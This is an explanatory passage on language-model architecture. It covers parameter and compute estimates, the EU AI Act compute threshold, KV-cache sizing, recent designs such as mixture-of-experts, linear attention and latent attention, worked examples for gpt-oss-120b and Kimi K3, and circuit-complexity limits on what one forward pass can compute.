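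Published sizes can also differ because researchers count different parameters. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) examines small models in which the two vocabulary grids hold 15% to 67% of all parameters. It reports parameter counts without these grids, with only the output grid, and with both. The count with only the output grid is the right one for estimating computation, because looking up an embedding in the input grid requires no multiplication.

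*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) left embeddings out of its parameter count, whereas the 2022 "Chinchilla" study counted all parameters, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. The two studies reached different conclusions about how large a model to train with a given amount of computation, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives this difference in counting as one of the main reasons.

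The parameter count is a useful summary of a transformer because the model's exact shape affects performance much less than its size. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on the same kind of text, so models of equal size may not always perform equally well.

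### Two operations per parameter, six in training

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and count each multiplication and each addition as one. FLOP per second measures a processor's speed. For every token, a transformer multiplies each weight by one activation and adds the product to a sum. A forward pass through a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token, which is about 250 million for GPT-2 small and 810 billion for Llama 3.1 405B.

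Training takes about three times as much. Consider one weight w that multiplies an activation x. The forward pass computes w × x. In the backward pass, the layer receives a gradient g from the layer above and computes two products. One is g × x, the gradient for the weight, and the other is g × w, which the layer below needs for its own gradients. Each of the three products comes with an addition, which makes six operations. For D training tokens, the total is

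C ≈ 6ND.

*ÜberWeb* (2026) still calls this the standard approximation. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, it takes N to be the number of active parameters.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta reports the same figure, but this is weak confirmation because companies often calculate their figures with the same formula.

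The hardware provides a separate check. For much of the training, Meta used 16,384 graphics processors, each performing about 400 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations take 67 days without interruptions. If Meta had claimed to have trained the model on these processors in two weeks, at least one of the figures would be wrong. The calculation should use the speed the processors actually reached, which was 41% of their theoretical maximum. Using the maximum would overstate the number of operations performed in a given time by a factor of 2.4.

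### The threshold in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses training computation to decide which models need closer supervision. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total, and is then classified as a model with systemic risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page shows that this threshold was still in force on 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments.

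Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, is well above the threshold. Its training would have passed the threshold after about 18 days on Meta's processors. Llama 3 70B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, is below it at 6.3 × 10²⁴. Qwen3-8B is also below it, at 1.7 × 10²⁴, even though it trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

Providers of models above the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt them. In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) says that it can impose fines from 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lower figure, 10²³ operations, helps to identify which models count as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's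 *General FAQ*.

The threshold is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The Commission can also classify a model below 10²⁵ as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, argues that computation is the best measure available before a model is released, because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders may be able to verify it. But the study also points out that better methods keep producing more capability from the same computation. It recommends using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would require raising it regularly.

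The Act allows the Commission to change the 10²⁵ threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. The Commission had not committed to a change.

### Why long texts cost more

The 2N rule counts the computation that uses the parameters to produce attention's queries, keys and values, but leaves out comparing the queries with the keys and averaging the values. The computation for these two steps depends on the length of the text.

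In a text of n tokens, each query is compared with n keys. Across all heads, the dot product of one query and one key takes about 2d operations, and adding the matching value to the weighted average takes another 2d. Each token therefore needs 4nd operations per layer for these two steps, and all n tokens need 4n²d. *LIMINAL* (2025) counts the same two steps for Llama 3. Everything else in a GPT-2-style layer takes 2 × 12d² = 24d² operations per token. The two steps take as many operations as the rest of the layer when 4nd = 24d², or n = 6d.

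For one layer as wide as those in GPT-2 small, the crossover is at 4,608 tokens:

| Length of text | Attention between tokens | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 3 billion operations | 14 billion |
| 4,608 tokens | 65 billion | 65 billion |
| 9,216 tokens | 261 billion | 130 billion |

When the text doubles from 4,608 to 9,216 tokens, the right column doubles and the middle one quadruples. GPT-2 small can't process texts this long, because it accepts only 1,024 tokens.

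Kaplan and colleagues count half as many operations for attention, which moves the crossover from 6d to 12d. Both figures can be correct. The 12d figure fits a program that processes a whole text and skips the masked pairs, because with a causal mask the average token attends to only half the text. The 6d figure applies to the last token, which attends to everything before it.

Wider models reach the crossover at longer text lengths, roughly 98,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. Most of that model's training used texts of 8,192 tokens, for which attention adds at most about 8%, so 6ND is a good estimate. The error is much larger for a small model with long texts, which is why *Distillation Scaling Laws* includes the attention term. When Llama 3 8B generates a token at the end of a text of 131,072 tokens, attention takes about 69 billion operations and everything else takes about 16 billion.

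### The key-value cache

The key-value cache, which saves the program from recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens, holds one key and one value per layer and head for each token. Its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

Most models store each number in two bytes. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, has 48 layers and 25 heads with 64 numbers each, so its keys and values take 2 × 48 × 25 × 64 × 2 = 307,200 bytes, or 300 KiB, per token (1 KiB is 1,024 bytes). Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and 128 numbers per head. Its 32 query heads share eight sets of keys and values, so it needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, per token. Counting the query heads instead would give a figure four times too large.

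GPT-2 XL accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so its cache never exceeds 300 MiB. Llama 3.1 8B accepts up to 131,072 tokens, and a cache for that many takes 16 GiB. The model's weights take about 15 GiB, at two bytes for each of its 8 billion parameters. Ten users with texts of this length can share one copy of the weights, but they need ten caches, which take 160 GiB in total.

The memory needed per token varies widely between current models. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists values from about 3 KiB to 850 KiB for 2026 designs. Multiplying this figure by the number of tokens in the text can overestimate the total memory, because some layers store only the most recent tokens.

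Memory can limit a model before computation does. At two bytes per number, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take about 810 GB. Meta trained it on processors with 80 GB each, so eleven of them are needed just to hold the weights. Training requires far more memory, because the program also stores gradients, activations and the running averages used to adjust each weight. A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its parameters, even though its computation depends only on those active for each token.

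### Why the rule fails for convolutional networks

ResNet-50, the convolutional network from the earlier comparisons, has about 25.6 million parameters and needs about 4 billion multiplications for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Including additions, the total is about 8 billion operations, whereas the 2N rule would give only 51 million.

The difference comes from weight sharing. The first layer has 7 × 7 × 3 × 64 = 9,408 weights and applies each one at 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions, for 118 million multiplications. The last layer has about 2 million weights and uses each one once. On average, ResNet-50 uses each weight about 160 times per image.

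A transformer also reuses its weights, once for every token, and the 2N rule works only because it counts the computation for a single token. A convolutional network has no such fixed unit, since the number of positions changes from layer to layer and grows with the image, so its computation has to be added up layer by layer. Processing one image with ResNet-50 takes about half as much computation as processing one token with Llama 3 8B, although Llama has about 300 times as many parameters.

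Many papers on image networks count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one "FLOP", so their figures must be doubled before comparing them with those for language models.

### What the estimates miss

The 6ND formula covers a single training run in which nothing goes wrong. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes 148 interruptions to faulty graphics processors alone. After an interruption, training resumes from the last saved copy of the model, and the processors repeat any work done since then. Developers also run experiments before the main training. Meta's test runs for choosing the model's size used at most 10²² operations each, so even a hundred of them would have added less than 3% to the main run's computation. A large run abandoned halfway could add much more.

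Whether such work counts towards a legal threshold depends on the definition. Erben and colleagues suggest counting all computation that directly contributes to the parameters of the released model, with specific exceptions. An abandoned run would presumably not count, although it uses just as much computation.

Fine-tuning usually adds little to a model's training computation. Training Llama 3.1 405B on another billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, less than 0.01% of the original total. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Reaching that threshold with Llama 3.1 405B would take more than 5 trillion tokens.

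Post-training can take more computation than the number of training tokens suggests, because the model often generates its own training material. Suppose developers have it write ten answers of equal length and train it only on the best one. Each token in that answer then takes 6N operations for training and 10 × 2N for generation, or 26N in total, while the formula counts only the 6N for training.

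A large model can also help train a smaller one. Meta used the 405B model to improve its smaller models during post-training, but a 6ND estimate for Llama 3 70B excludes the computation used to train the larger model.

The total also excludes computation after training. At 2N operations per token, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations for a 500-token answer, and 40 times as many if it writes out its reasoning first and produces 20,000 tokens. Models that reason at length can do better on hard tasks without more training, so Erben and colleagues warn that training computation has become a weaker guide to capability. Running a model can also end up taking more computation than training it. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two are equal once it has processed about 47 trillion tokens for its users, three times the number it trained on.

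Companies don't publish N or D for many of the most capable models, which is the main obstacle to these estimates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tries to estimate the size of such models from how many facts they recall correctly. This evidence is indirect, since the number of facts also depends on a model's training data.

A rough range can still be enough to answer some questions. If a model has between 200 billion and 1 trillion active parameters and was trained on 10 to 40 trillion tokens, its training took between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The upper figure is 20 times the lower one, but both are above the EU threshold.

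## Reading the specification of a current language model

Developers who release a model's weights usually publish a model card, a configuration file with the sizes of all its parts, and sometimes a technical report. These documents are full of abbreviations, but six questions are enough to make sense of most of them:

1. Which layers move information between tokens?
2. How far back can each of these layers reach?
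3. What does the model store for each token?
4. Which parameters does it use for each token?
5. How do the layers connect?
6. What do the developers leave out?

Nearly all of these models are still decoder-only transformers with altered parts. Raschka finds in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that most recent changes are meant to make processing long texts more efficient. Reasoning models and agents, which work through long series of steps and tool calls, produce far more tokens than a simple chatbot.

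### How far each layer reaches

In full attention, every token can use all earlier tokens, and the computation grows with the square of the text's length. The simplest way to reduce it is a *sliding window*, which limits each token to the most recent ones. With a window of 128 tokens, a token cannot directly use one 200 places back in the same layer. Stacking layers extends this reach, as it does with convolutions, so 18 such layers could pass information across 18 × 127 = 2,286 tokens. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cites research showing that the range these layers use in practice is much smaller, as with the receptive fields of convolutional networks. Designers therefore mix windowed layers with a few full-attention layers. Laguna XS.2, a coding model by Poolside, has 30 layers with a window of 512 tokens and 10 that cover the whole text.

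*Sparse attention* with a learned selector can reach any earlier token but uses only a few at a time. A small extra network, the indexer, uses little compute to score every earlier position. Attention then uses only the highest-scoring positions (512 in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The indexer still has to go through the whole text, and the model has to keep the data for every position because the next token may need a different selection. If the indexer gives a relevant passage a low score, the layer can't use that passage.

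### Layers that keep a running state

Recurrent layers avoid this growth by keeping a state of fixed size. In *linear attention*, the most common version today, the state is a grid of numbers S. For each token, the layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q, as in ordinary attention. It then updates the state and reads from it:

S ← S + vkᵀ, output = Sq.

The product vkᵀ is a grid of every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k. If S starts at zero, the output equals the sum of all values so far, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. This is attention without the softmax, but the layer no longer needs the individual keys and values.

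Suppose "Paris" has the key (1, 0) and "Houston" the key (0, 1), while the value (1, 0) means France and (0, 1) means Texas. A text places Paris in France and Houston in Texas, then says Paris is in Texas in this novel. With the rule above, a query for "Paris" returns (1, 1), a mixture of France and Texas, because the layer can only add the new value to the old one.

The *delta rule* corrects this. It first computes Sk, the value that the state currently returns for the key, and stores only the difference from the new value:

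S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ.

The layer computes β, a number that is usually between 0 and 1, from the current token. With β = 1, the new value fully replaces the old one:

| Latest statement | Result for "Paris", plain rule | Result for "Paris", delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Houston is in Texas | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Paris is in Texas | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The order of the statements matters with the delta rule, because later statements overwrite earlier ones, but not with the plain rule, which only adds them together.

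The size of the state limits how much it can store. If keys have two numbers, at most two entries can avoid interfering with each other. If "Rome" gets the key (0.6, 0.8), the plain rule adds 0.6 times Rome's value to every later result for "Paris". Keys of 128 numbers allow at most 128 non-interfering entries per head, while a long text may contain thousands of facts.

Many recurrent layers also shrink the old state a little at each step to make room. *Gated DeltaNet* combines this with the delta rule. Mamba-2, a *state-space layer*, uses the simpler update S ← aS + vkᵀ, where the layer computes the factor a from the current token. If a stays at 0.99, an entry fades to 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and to 0.004% after 1,000. A model can learn to keep this factor close to 1 when something is worth remembering, but it has to compute the factor before it has processed any later question.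 For this reason, most designers build *hybrids*, which combine recurrent layers with some attention layers that can look up the exact tokens.

### What the model stores for each token

In the original transformer, each attention head has its own keys and values. *Grouped-query attention* lets several query heads share one set. If 64 query heads share eight sets, the key-value cache shrinks to an eighth of its size. The heads in a group can still attend to different tokens, but they compute their attention weights from the same keys and apply them to the same values. In multi-query attention, the extreme case, all heads share one set.

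*Multi-head latent attention* stores one short vector per token, and every head can derive its own keys and values from it. Kimi K3, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 96 heads with keys and values of 128 numbers each. Storing them separately would take 2 × 96 × 128 = 24,576 numbers per token in each layer. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, which summarises the model's configuration file, the shared vector has 512 numbers and a separate part of the key has another 64, so the cache holds only 576. This method requires additional computation and limits how much information the heads can keep about each token.

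A model can also share the cache between layers. Gemma 4 E2B, Google's small model for phones, has 35 layers, but only the first 15 compute their own keys and values. The other 20 reuse those of an earlier layer, which saves 2.7 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek V4 instead merges neighbouring tokens. Some of its layers combine every 128 tokens into one entry, which discards detail, so they also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. Raschka points out that DeepSeek published no experiment isolating the effect of this compression on quality. The model's good results come from its new architecture, better data and other changes in training together.

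### Which parameters each token uses

A *mixture of experts* replaces the feed-forward block with many smaller ones, the experts. For each token, a small grid of weights called the router computes a score for every expert, and the token passes only through those with the highest scores. Suppose four experts get the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the layer uses the best two. A softmax over their scores gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer adds their outputs in these proportions. The parameters used to process a token are its *active parameters*.

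The router selects experts separately for each token in each layer, and nobody assigns topics to the experts. Despite the name, an expert therefore needn't specialise in a subject such as law or medicine.

A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its experts. It is also harder to train, because if the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others have little to learn from. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash corrects for this by raising the scores of underused experts when it selects experts, but it uses the unadjusted scores to weight their outputs. It makes separate corrections for text and images, since an expert that is used often for one may be used rarely for the other.

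*Lookup memories* add parameters in large tables. The model fetches one row from a table, as it does for embeddings, instead of multiplying by a grid of weights. Gemma 4 E2B uses such tables to give every layer a small extra vector for the current token. Google lists 2.3 billion "effective" parameters for this model, or 5.1 billion with all embeddings. Raschka would like to see it compared with ordinary models of both sizes, because readers currently have only Google's word that the tables are worthwhile.

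### How the layers connect

In a standard transformer, each block adds its output to a single residual stream. DeepSeek V4 keeps four parallel streams. Before each block, the model combines the streams into one vector of normal size, and afterwards it distributes the block's output among them. It also mixes the streams with each other in proportions it computes from the token.

Without restrictions, this mixing can make the values in the streams grow at each layer, and a factor of 1.1 per layer grows to about 300 over 60 layers. DeepSeek therefore requires the mixing weights to be non-negative and every row and column of the grid to add up to 1. If the rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), two streams holding 4 and 0 become 3.6 and 0.4, which still add up to 4. In DeepSeek's tests on a model with 27 billion parameters, using four streams increased training time by 6.7%. Much of the added time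 comes from moving the larger streams in and out of memory, which a count of operations doesn't include.

Kimi K3 uses *attention residuals* instead. Its layers give different weights to the outputs of earlier parts of the network, much as attention gives different weights to earlier tokens. This changes how information moves between layers, not between tokens, so it doesn't let the model use text from further back.

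### How common each design is

Raschka's online gallery of open language models had 101 entries in a count from September 2026. The categories overlap, because one model can combine several designs:

| Design | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention and close relatives | 65 | Llama 3 8B, gpt-oss-120b |
| Latent attention | 24 | DeepSeek V3, Kimi K3 |
| Mix of windowed and global layers | 27 | Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-120b |
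| Recurrent or linear-attention layers | 22 | Qwen3.5, Nemotron 3 Super, Kimi K3 |
| Sparse attention | 10 | GLM-5, MiniMax M3 |
| Separate keys and values for every head | 3 | GPT-2 XL, OLMo 3 7B |
| No self-attention | 1 | xLSTM 7B |

The figures for recurrent layers and sparse attention combine several rows of Raschka's count. Twenty-one of the 22 models with recurrent layers also have attention layers.

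The count measures how many open designs use a method, not how many people use it or how well it works. The gallery lists several sizes of Qwen3 separately, includes old models such as GPT-2 XL, and has no closed models.

### A worked example: gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) answers most of the six questions on two pages. The larger model has 36 layers and a residual stream of 2,880 numbers.

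All 36 layers mix tokens through attention, alternating between a window of 128 tokens and full attention over up to 131,072 tokens. Unusually, each head has a learned extra term in the denominator of the softmax, which lets it take in very little when no token is relevant. In the toy transformer from earlier, the denominator was 7.14, so an extra term of the same size would halve all the attention weights.

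Each layer has 64 query heads that share eight sets of keys and values, with 64 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, a layer stores 2 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 2,048 bytes, or 2 KiB, per token. Of the 36 layers, 18 are windowed and need to keep only the last 128 tokens, which takes 4.5 MiB in total. The cache for the other 18 grows by 36 KiB per token, reaching 4.5 GiB at full length.

The model has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. The published breakdown makes it possible to check the second figure:

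| Part | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (4 of 128 in each layer) | 114.7 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Attention | 0.96 billion | 0.96 billion |
| Vocabulary grids | 1.16 billion | 0.58 billion |
| Sum | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion |

OpenAI counts the parameters in the output grid as active, but not those in the embedding table. Estimating the computation per token from the total parameter count instead of the active count would overestimate it by a factor of about 23.

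OpenAI stores the experts' weights at 4.25 bits each instead of the usual 16, which reduces the whole model to 60.8 GiB, small enough to fit on a single processor with 80 GB of memory. This compression, called *quantisation*, stores the weights less precisely but does not change the pattern of operations.

The layers connect through an ordinary residual stream. The main gap in the model card is the training data, which it describes only as "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge. It gives the training time as 2.1 million processor-hours. At the speed Meta reached with Llama 3.1 405B, this would be about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, though mixture-of-experts models often run less efficiently.

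### A worked example: Kimi K3

The specification of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* is harder to read because nearly every part differs from the standard transformer. Of its 93 layers, 69 use *Kimi Delta Attention*, a form of linear attention that uses the delta rule. The other 24 use latent attention, and the configuration file lists them as every fourth layer and the last one. The context window holds up to 1,048,576 tokens.

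Only the 24 latent-attention layers store something for each token. Each stores 576 two-byte numbers, so a token takes 24 × 576 × 2 = 27,648 bytes, or 27 KiB. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, gives the same figure, versus 105 KB if all 93 layers used latent attention. For a text of maximum length, the cache takes 27 GiB.

The other 69 layers keep a fixed-size state. Each layer has 96 heads, and each head stores a 128 × 128 grid of numbers, for a total of about 109 million numbers across the 69 layers. At four bytes per number, this takes 434 MB whether the text has ten tokens or a million. Latent attention in the same layers would need that much memory only after about 5,500 tokens, so for shorter texts the recurrent layers use more memory than latent attention would.

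Kimi K3 has no explicit position encoding. Its recurrent layers process the text in order, so their states already depend on each token's position.

The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and each token uses 104 billion of them, or 3.7%. Each layer except one has 896 experts and sends every token through 16 of them, plus two shared experts that process all tokens. Dividing 16 by 896 gives only 1.8%, and the model's dimensions explain the difference. The experts work on vectors of 3,584 numbers, half the width of the residual stream, and have 3,072 hidden neurons. With three grids of weights each, they have 33 million parameters apiece:

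- All experts: 92 × 896 × 33 million ≈ 2.7 trillion.
- Experts that one token uses: 92 × 16 × 33 million ≈ 49 billion.

Every token uses the remaining 55 billion active parameters, which are in parts such as attention and the shared experts. Making the experts sparser could therefore reduce the computation by less than half.

Even at about four bits per weight, the model takes roughly 1.5 TB of memory, and Moonshot recommends systems with at least 64 processors.

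Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), claims that the model has about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of its predecessor, Kimi K2. The company measured this itself, and the figure combines the effects of changes to the architecture, training method and data, so it can't show how much any one of them contributed. The model card doesn't give the number of training tokens.

Moonshot warns in the launch post that the model's output can become very unstable if a program doesn't pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it. The company attributes this to training, in which the model always had its full reasoning history, rather than to the many recurrent layers in the architecture.

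### What is still changing

Moonshot changed Kimi K3's design within a few months, releasing the weights of its successor, K3.1 Pro, in November 2026. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 recurrent layers but replaces latent attention with sparse attention in the other 24.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from September 2026, uses 8 billion active parameters for each token of the user's input and 16 billion for each token it generates. The first 20 of its 40 layers form an "encoder" and the last 20 a "decoder". Unlike the encoder of the original transformer, this one has a causal mask.

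The saving is possible because the model doesn't have to predict anything at most positions of the input, so the upper layers need only the keys and values of those tokens. In a normal transformer, each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so every token has to pass through the whole network. In DeepSeek's design, the decoder computes the keys and values for its long-range attention directly from the encoder's output. Most input tokens can then skip the decoder, which nearly halves the computation for reading a long input. The most recent tokens still have to go through it because the decoder also has a sliding window.

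The cache is also unusually small. The part that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, or less than 1 GB for a million tokens, which is about a quarter of the figure for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Several layers share one set of compressed entries, and some also reuse another layer's selection instead of running their own indexer. In the decoder, the first indexer searches the whole text and picks 16,384 candidate positions, and later indexers search only those. Part of the saving comes from storing most of the cache at about four bits per number, so a direct comparison with Kimi K3's 27 KiB at 16 bits would reflect differences in precision as well as architecture.

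A lookup memory called Engram adds 196 billion parameters to the 552 billion in the rest of the network. It turns the last two, three and four tokens into row numbers in large tables and fetches those rows. There are far more combinations of tokens than rows, so different phrases sometimes share a row. The model uses eight tables of different sizes for each phrase length, so two phrases that share a row in one table rarely do so in all eight. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the program can fetch the rows from cheaper memory before the layer needs them.

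Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released in August 2026, uses several of the same ideas. LMSYS (2026), a research organisation that helped adapt SGLang to the model, describes it as an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture. According to SemiAnalysis, its 48 layers repeat a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one with sparse attention. The model also has a residual stream with four branches and a lookup memory for short sequences of tokens. The main network has 125 billion parameters and the lookup tables have another 51 billion, so the model's size is given as either 125 billion or 176 billion. Each token uses 6 billion parameters.

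If two companies choose similar designs, that is some evidence that the designs are useful, but companies also copy promising ideas from each other's papers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the new model's base version matches the much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro in knowledge, reasoning and programming. The paper also credits better training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

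### Judging a "post-transformer" announcement

Some companies, such as Pathway with BDH-CQ and Subquadratic with SubQ, present a new design as the successor to the transformer. The six questions come first here too, because a model announced as "post-transformer" may still contain attention layers. How credible the claim is then depends on who measured the results, at what scale, and against what baseline.

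*Kimi Linear*, the paper that introduced Kimi Delta Attention, makes a fairly strong claim. Moonshot trained its hybrid and a model with full attention on 1.4 trillion tokens each, and reports that the hybrid did better on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. The scale was substantial (48 billion parameters, of which each token uses 3 billion), but the developers ran the comparison themselves. Because a quarter of the hybrid's layers still use full attention, the result supports replacing most attention layers, not all of them. Moonshot later used the same pattern in a model almost 60 times larger, which suggests that the company trusts the result.

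In 2025, Pathway's researchers compared the original BDH design with GPT-2-type transformers at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and reported similar performance with the same training data. This was a sensible first experiment, but GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Kimi K3 has 2,800 times as many parameters as the largest model in the comparison. Many designs that work well when small lose their advantage as they grow. The result also may not hold for BDH-CQ. To show that BDH-CQ can replace current transformers, Pathway would have to compare it with a recent hybrid trained on the same data with the same amount of computation, and let outsiders repeat the tests. A high score on one type of puzzle wouldn't be enough, particularly if the company trained the model for that puzzle and compared it with general-purpose chatbots.

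Subquadratic is named for computation that grows more slowly than the square of the text's length. This was once a clear difference from transformers, but many current models achieve something similar. By DeepSeek's own count, which gives less weight to low-precision operations, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needs only a quarter more computation to generate a token when the text grows from 4,000 to a million tokens. Comparing SubQ with full attention would therefore exaggerate SubQ's advantage, and the fair baseline is a current sparse or hybrid model.

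A large speedup in attention may produce a much smaller speedup in the whole model. If attention takes half of a model's running time and a new method makes it 50 times faster, the whole model becomes only about twice as fast. A large context window is weak evidence that a model handles long texts well, because it may accept millions of tokens and still fail to use most of them. Finding one sentence in a long text is much easier than combining facts from many places, so both need testing. If the company started from the weights of an existing transformer and replaced the attention layers, rather than training the model from scratch, much of the model's ability may come from the original.

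When only the developer has access to a model, nobody else can check the figures the developer reports, however detailed they are. Published weights let others repeat the tests, but a full comparison also requires the training code and data.

### What closed models leave out

For the leading closed models, outsiders can't answer most of the six questions. Moonshot's model card compares Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on dozens of tests, but nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can compare the models' layers, cache or active parameters. OpenAI stated in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that it was withholding the model's architecture and size. Google has described some Gemini models as mixture-of-experts transformers without saying how many parameters or experts they have.

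A company's open models are uncertain evidence about the architecture of its closed ones. OpenAI writes that it used similar post-training methods for gpt-oss and its closed model o3, but this doesn't mean the two share an architecture. Prices and speeds are uncertain evidence too, because they also depend on the hardware, the number of users served at once, and the company's profit margin. Anyone who says "GPT-5.6 Sol makes this mistake because of its sliding windows" is therefore assuming a fact about the model that OpenAI hasn't published.

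## Working out what a model can compute in one pass

Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and each forward pass runs through them once, whether the next token completes a common phrase or gives the result of a long calculation. Within each layer, the model processes all tokens in parallel, so the number of sequential steps in a pass stays the same however long or difficult the input is.

### A shell game with five cups

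Five cups stand in a row at positions 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup at position 3. Someone swaps two cups at a time, and the model has to name the ball's final position:

| Swap | Ball's position afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 |

A person would follow the ball one swap at a time, which takes 1,000 sequential steps for 1,000 swaps. A model with 93 layers can't use this method if it has to answer in one pass, even if every layer handles one swap.

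If the model writes the ball's position after each swap, each forward pass only has to look up the last written position and the next swap on the list, then work out one new position. A chain of thought like this adds computation because the number of passes grows with the list, so a list of 1,000 swaps gets 1,000 passes.

The model has to write down the ball's position because information moves only upwards during a pass. Attention can carry a result from layer 80 to later tokens, but only to layer 81 and above. Once the model has written the result as a token, the result re-enters the network at the first layer as an embedding. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b has about 200,000 tokens, so each written token conveys at most about 18 bits. That is plenty for the ball's position, but much less than the residual stream can hold, with 2,880 numbers per token.

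### Combining swaps in pairs

There is a faster method that doesn't follow the ball at all. Each swap is a rule for where the cup at each position goes, and two neighbouring rules can be merged into one before anyone knows where the ball is. For the four swaps above, this gives:

| Cup at position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved by swaps one and two to | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
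| Moved by swaps three and four to | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Moved by all four to | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The ball starts at 3, so the last row gives 4, as before. The two rows above it don't depend on each other, so a network can compute them at the same time. Each round of merging halves the number of rules, so four swaps take two rounds, 1,000 take ten, and a million take 20.

To estimate whether a task fits into one pass, we therefore need the number of rounds in the best parallel method, which can be far smaller than the number of steps a person would take:

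| Task | Steps one at a time | Rounds in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a lamp is on after 1,000 possible flips of its switch | 1,000 | A fixed number for any list, because it's enough to count the flips |
| Follow 1,000 swaps of five cups | 1,000 | 10 |
| Square a number 1,000 times, each time keeping the remainder after division by a large fixed number | 1,000 | No general shortcut known |

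### The limit for a fixed number of layers

Complexity theorists study such questions using circuits, which are networks of simple gates that work on zeros and ones. The *depth* of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output (*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, 2026). A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. A problem is in the class *TC⁰* if circuits of threshold gates can solve it with the same depth for every input length n and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n.

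Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. The main operations in a layer are multiplications and sums, including attention's sums over all n tokens, and threshold circuits can add n numbers at a fixed depth. Each layer therefore corresponds to a fixed number of levels of gates. The proof assumes that the number of bits in each activation grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n. This is fairly realistic, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20.

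The lamp problem is in TC⁰. The shell game with five or more cups is in a class called *NC¹*, whose circuits have gates with at most two inputs and a depth that grows with the logarithm of n, as the number of merging rounds did above. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that this game is also "NC¹-complete", meaning that any other problem in NC¹ can be converted into it. If TC⁰ contained the shell game, it would therefore contain all of NC¹.

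Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) point out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that nobody has proved that even one problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰. The claim that a fixed-depth transformer can't play the shell game for lists of every length therefore depends on a conjecture, unlike the earlier proof that a single neuron can't compute XOR.

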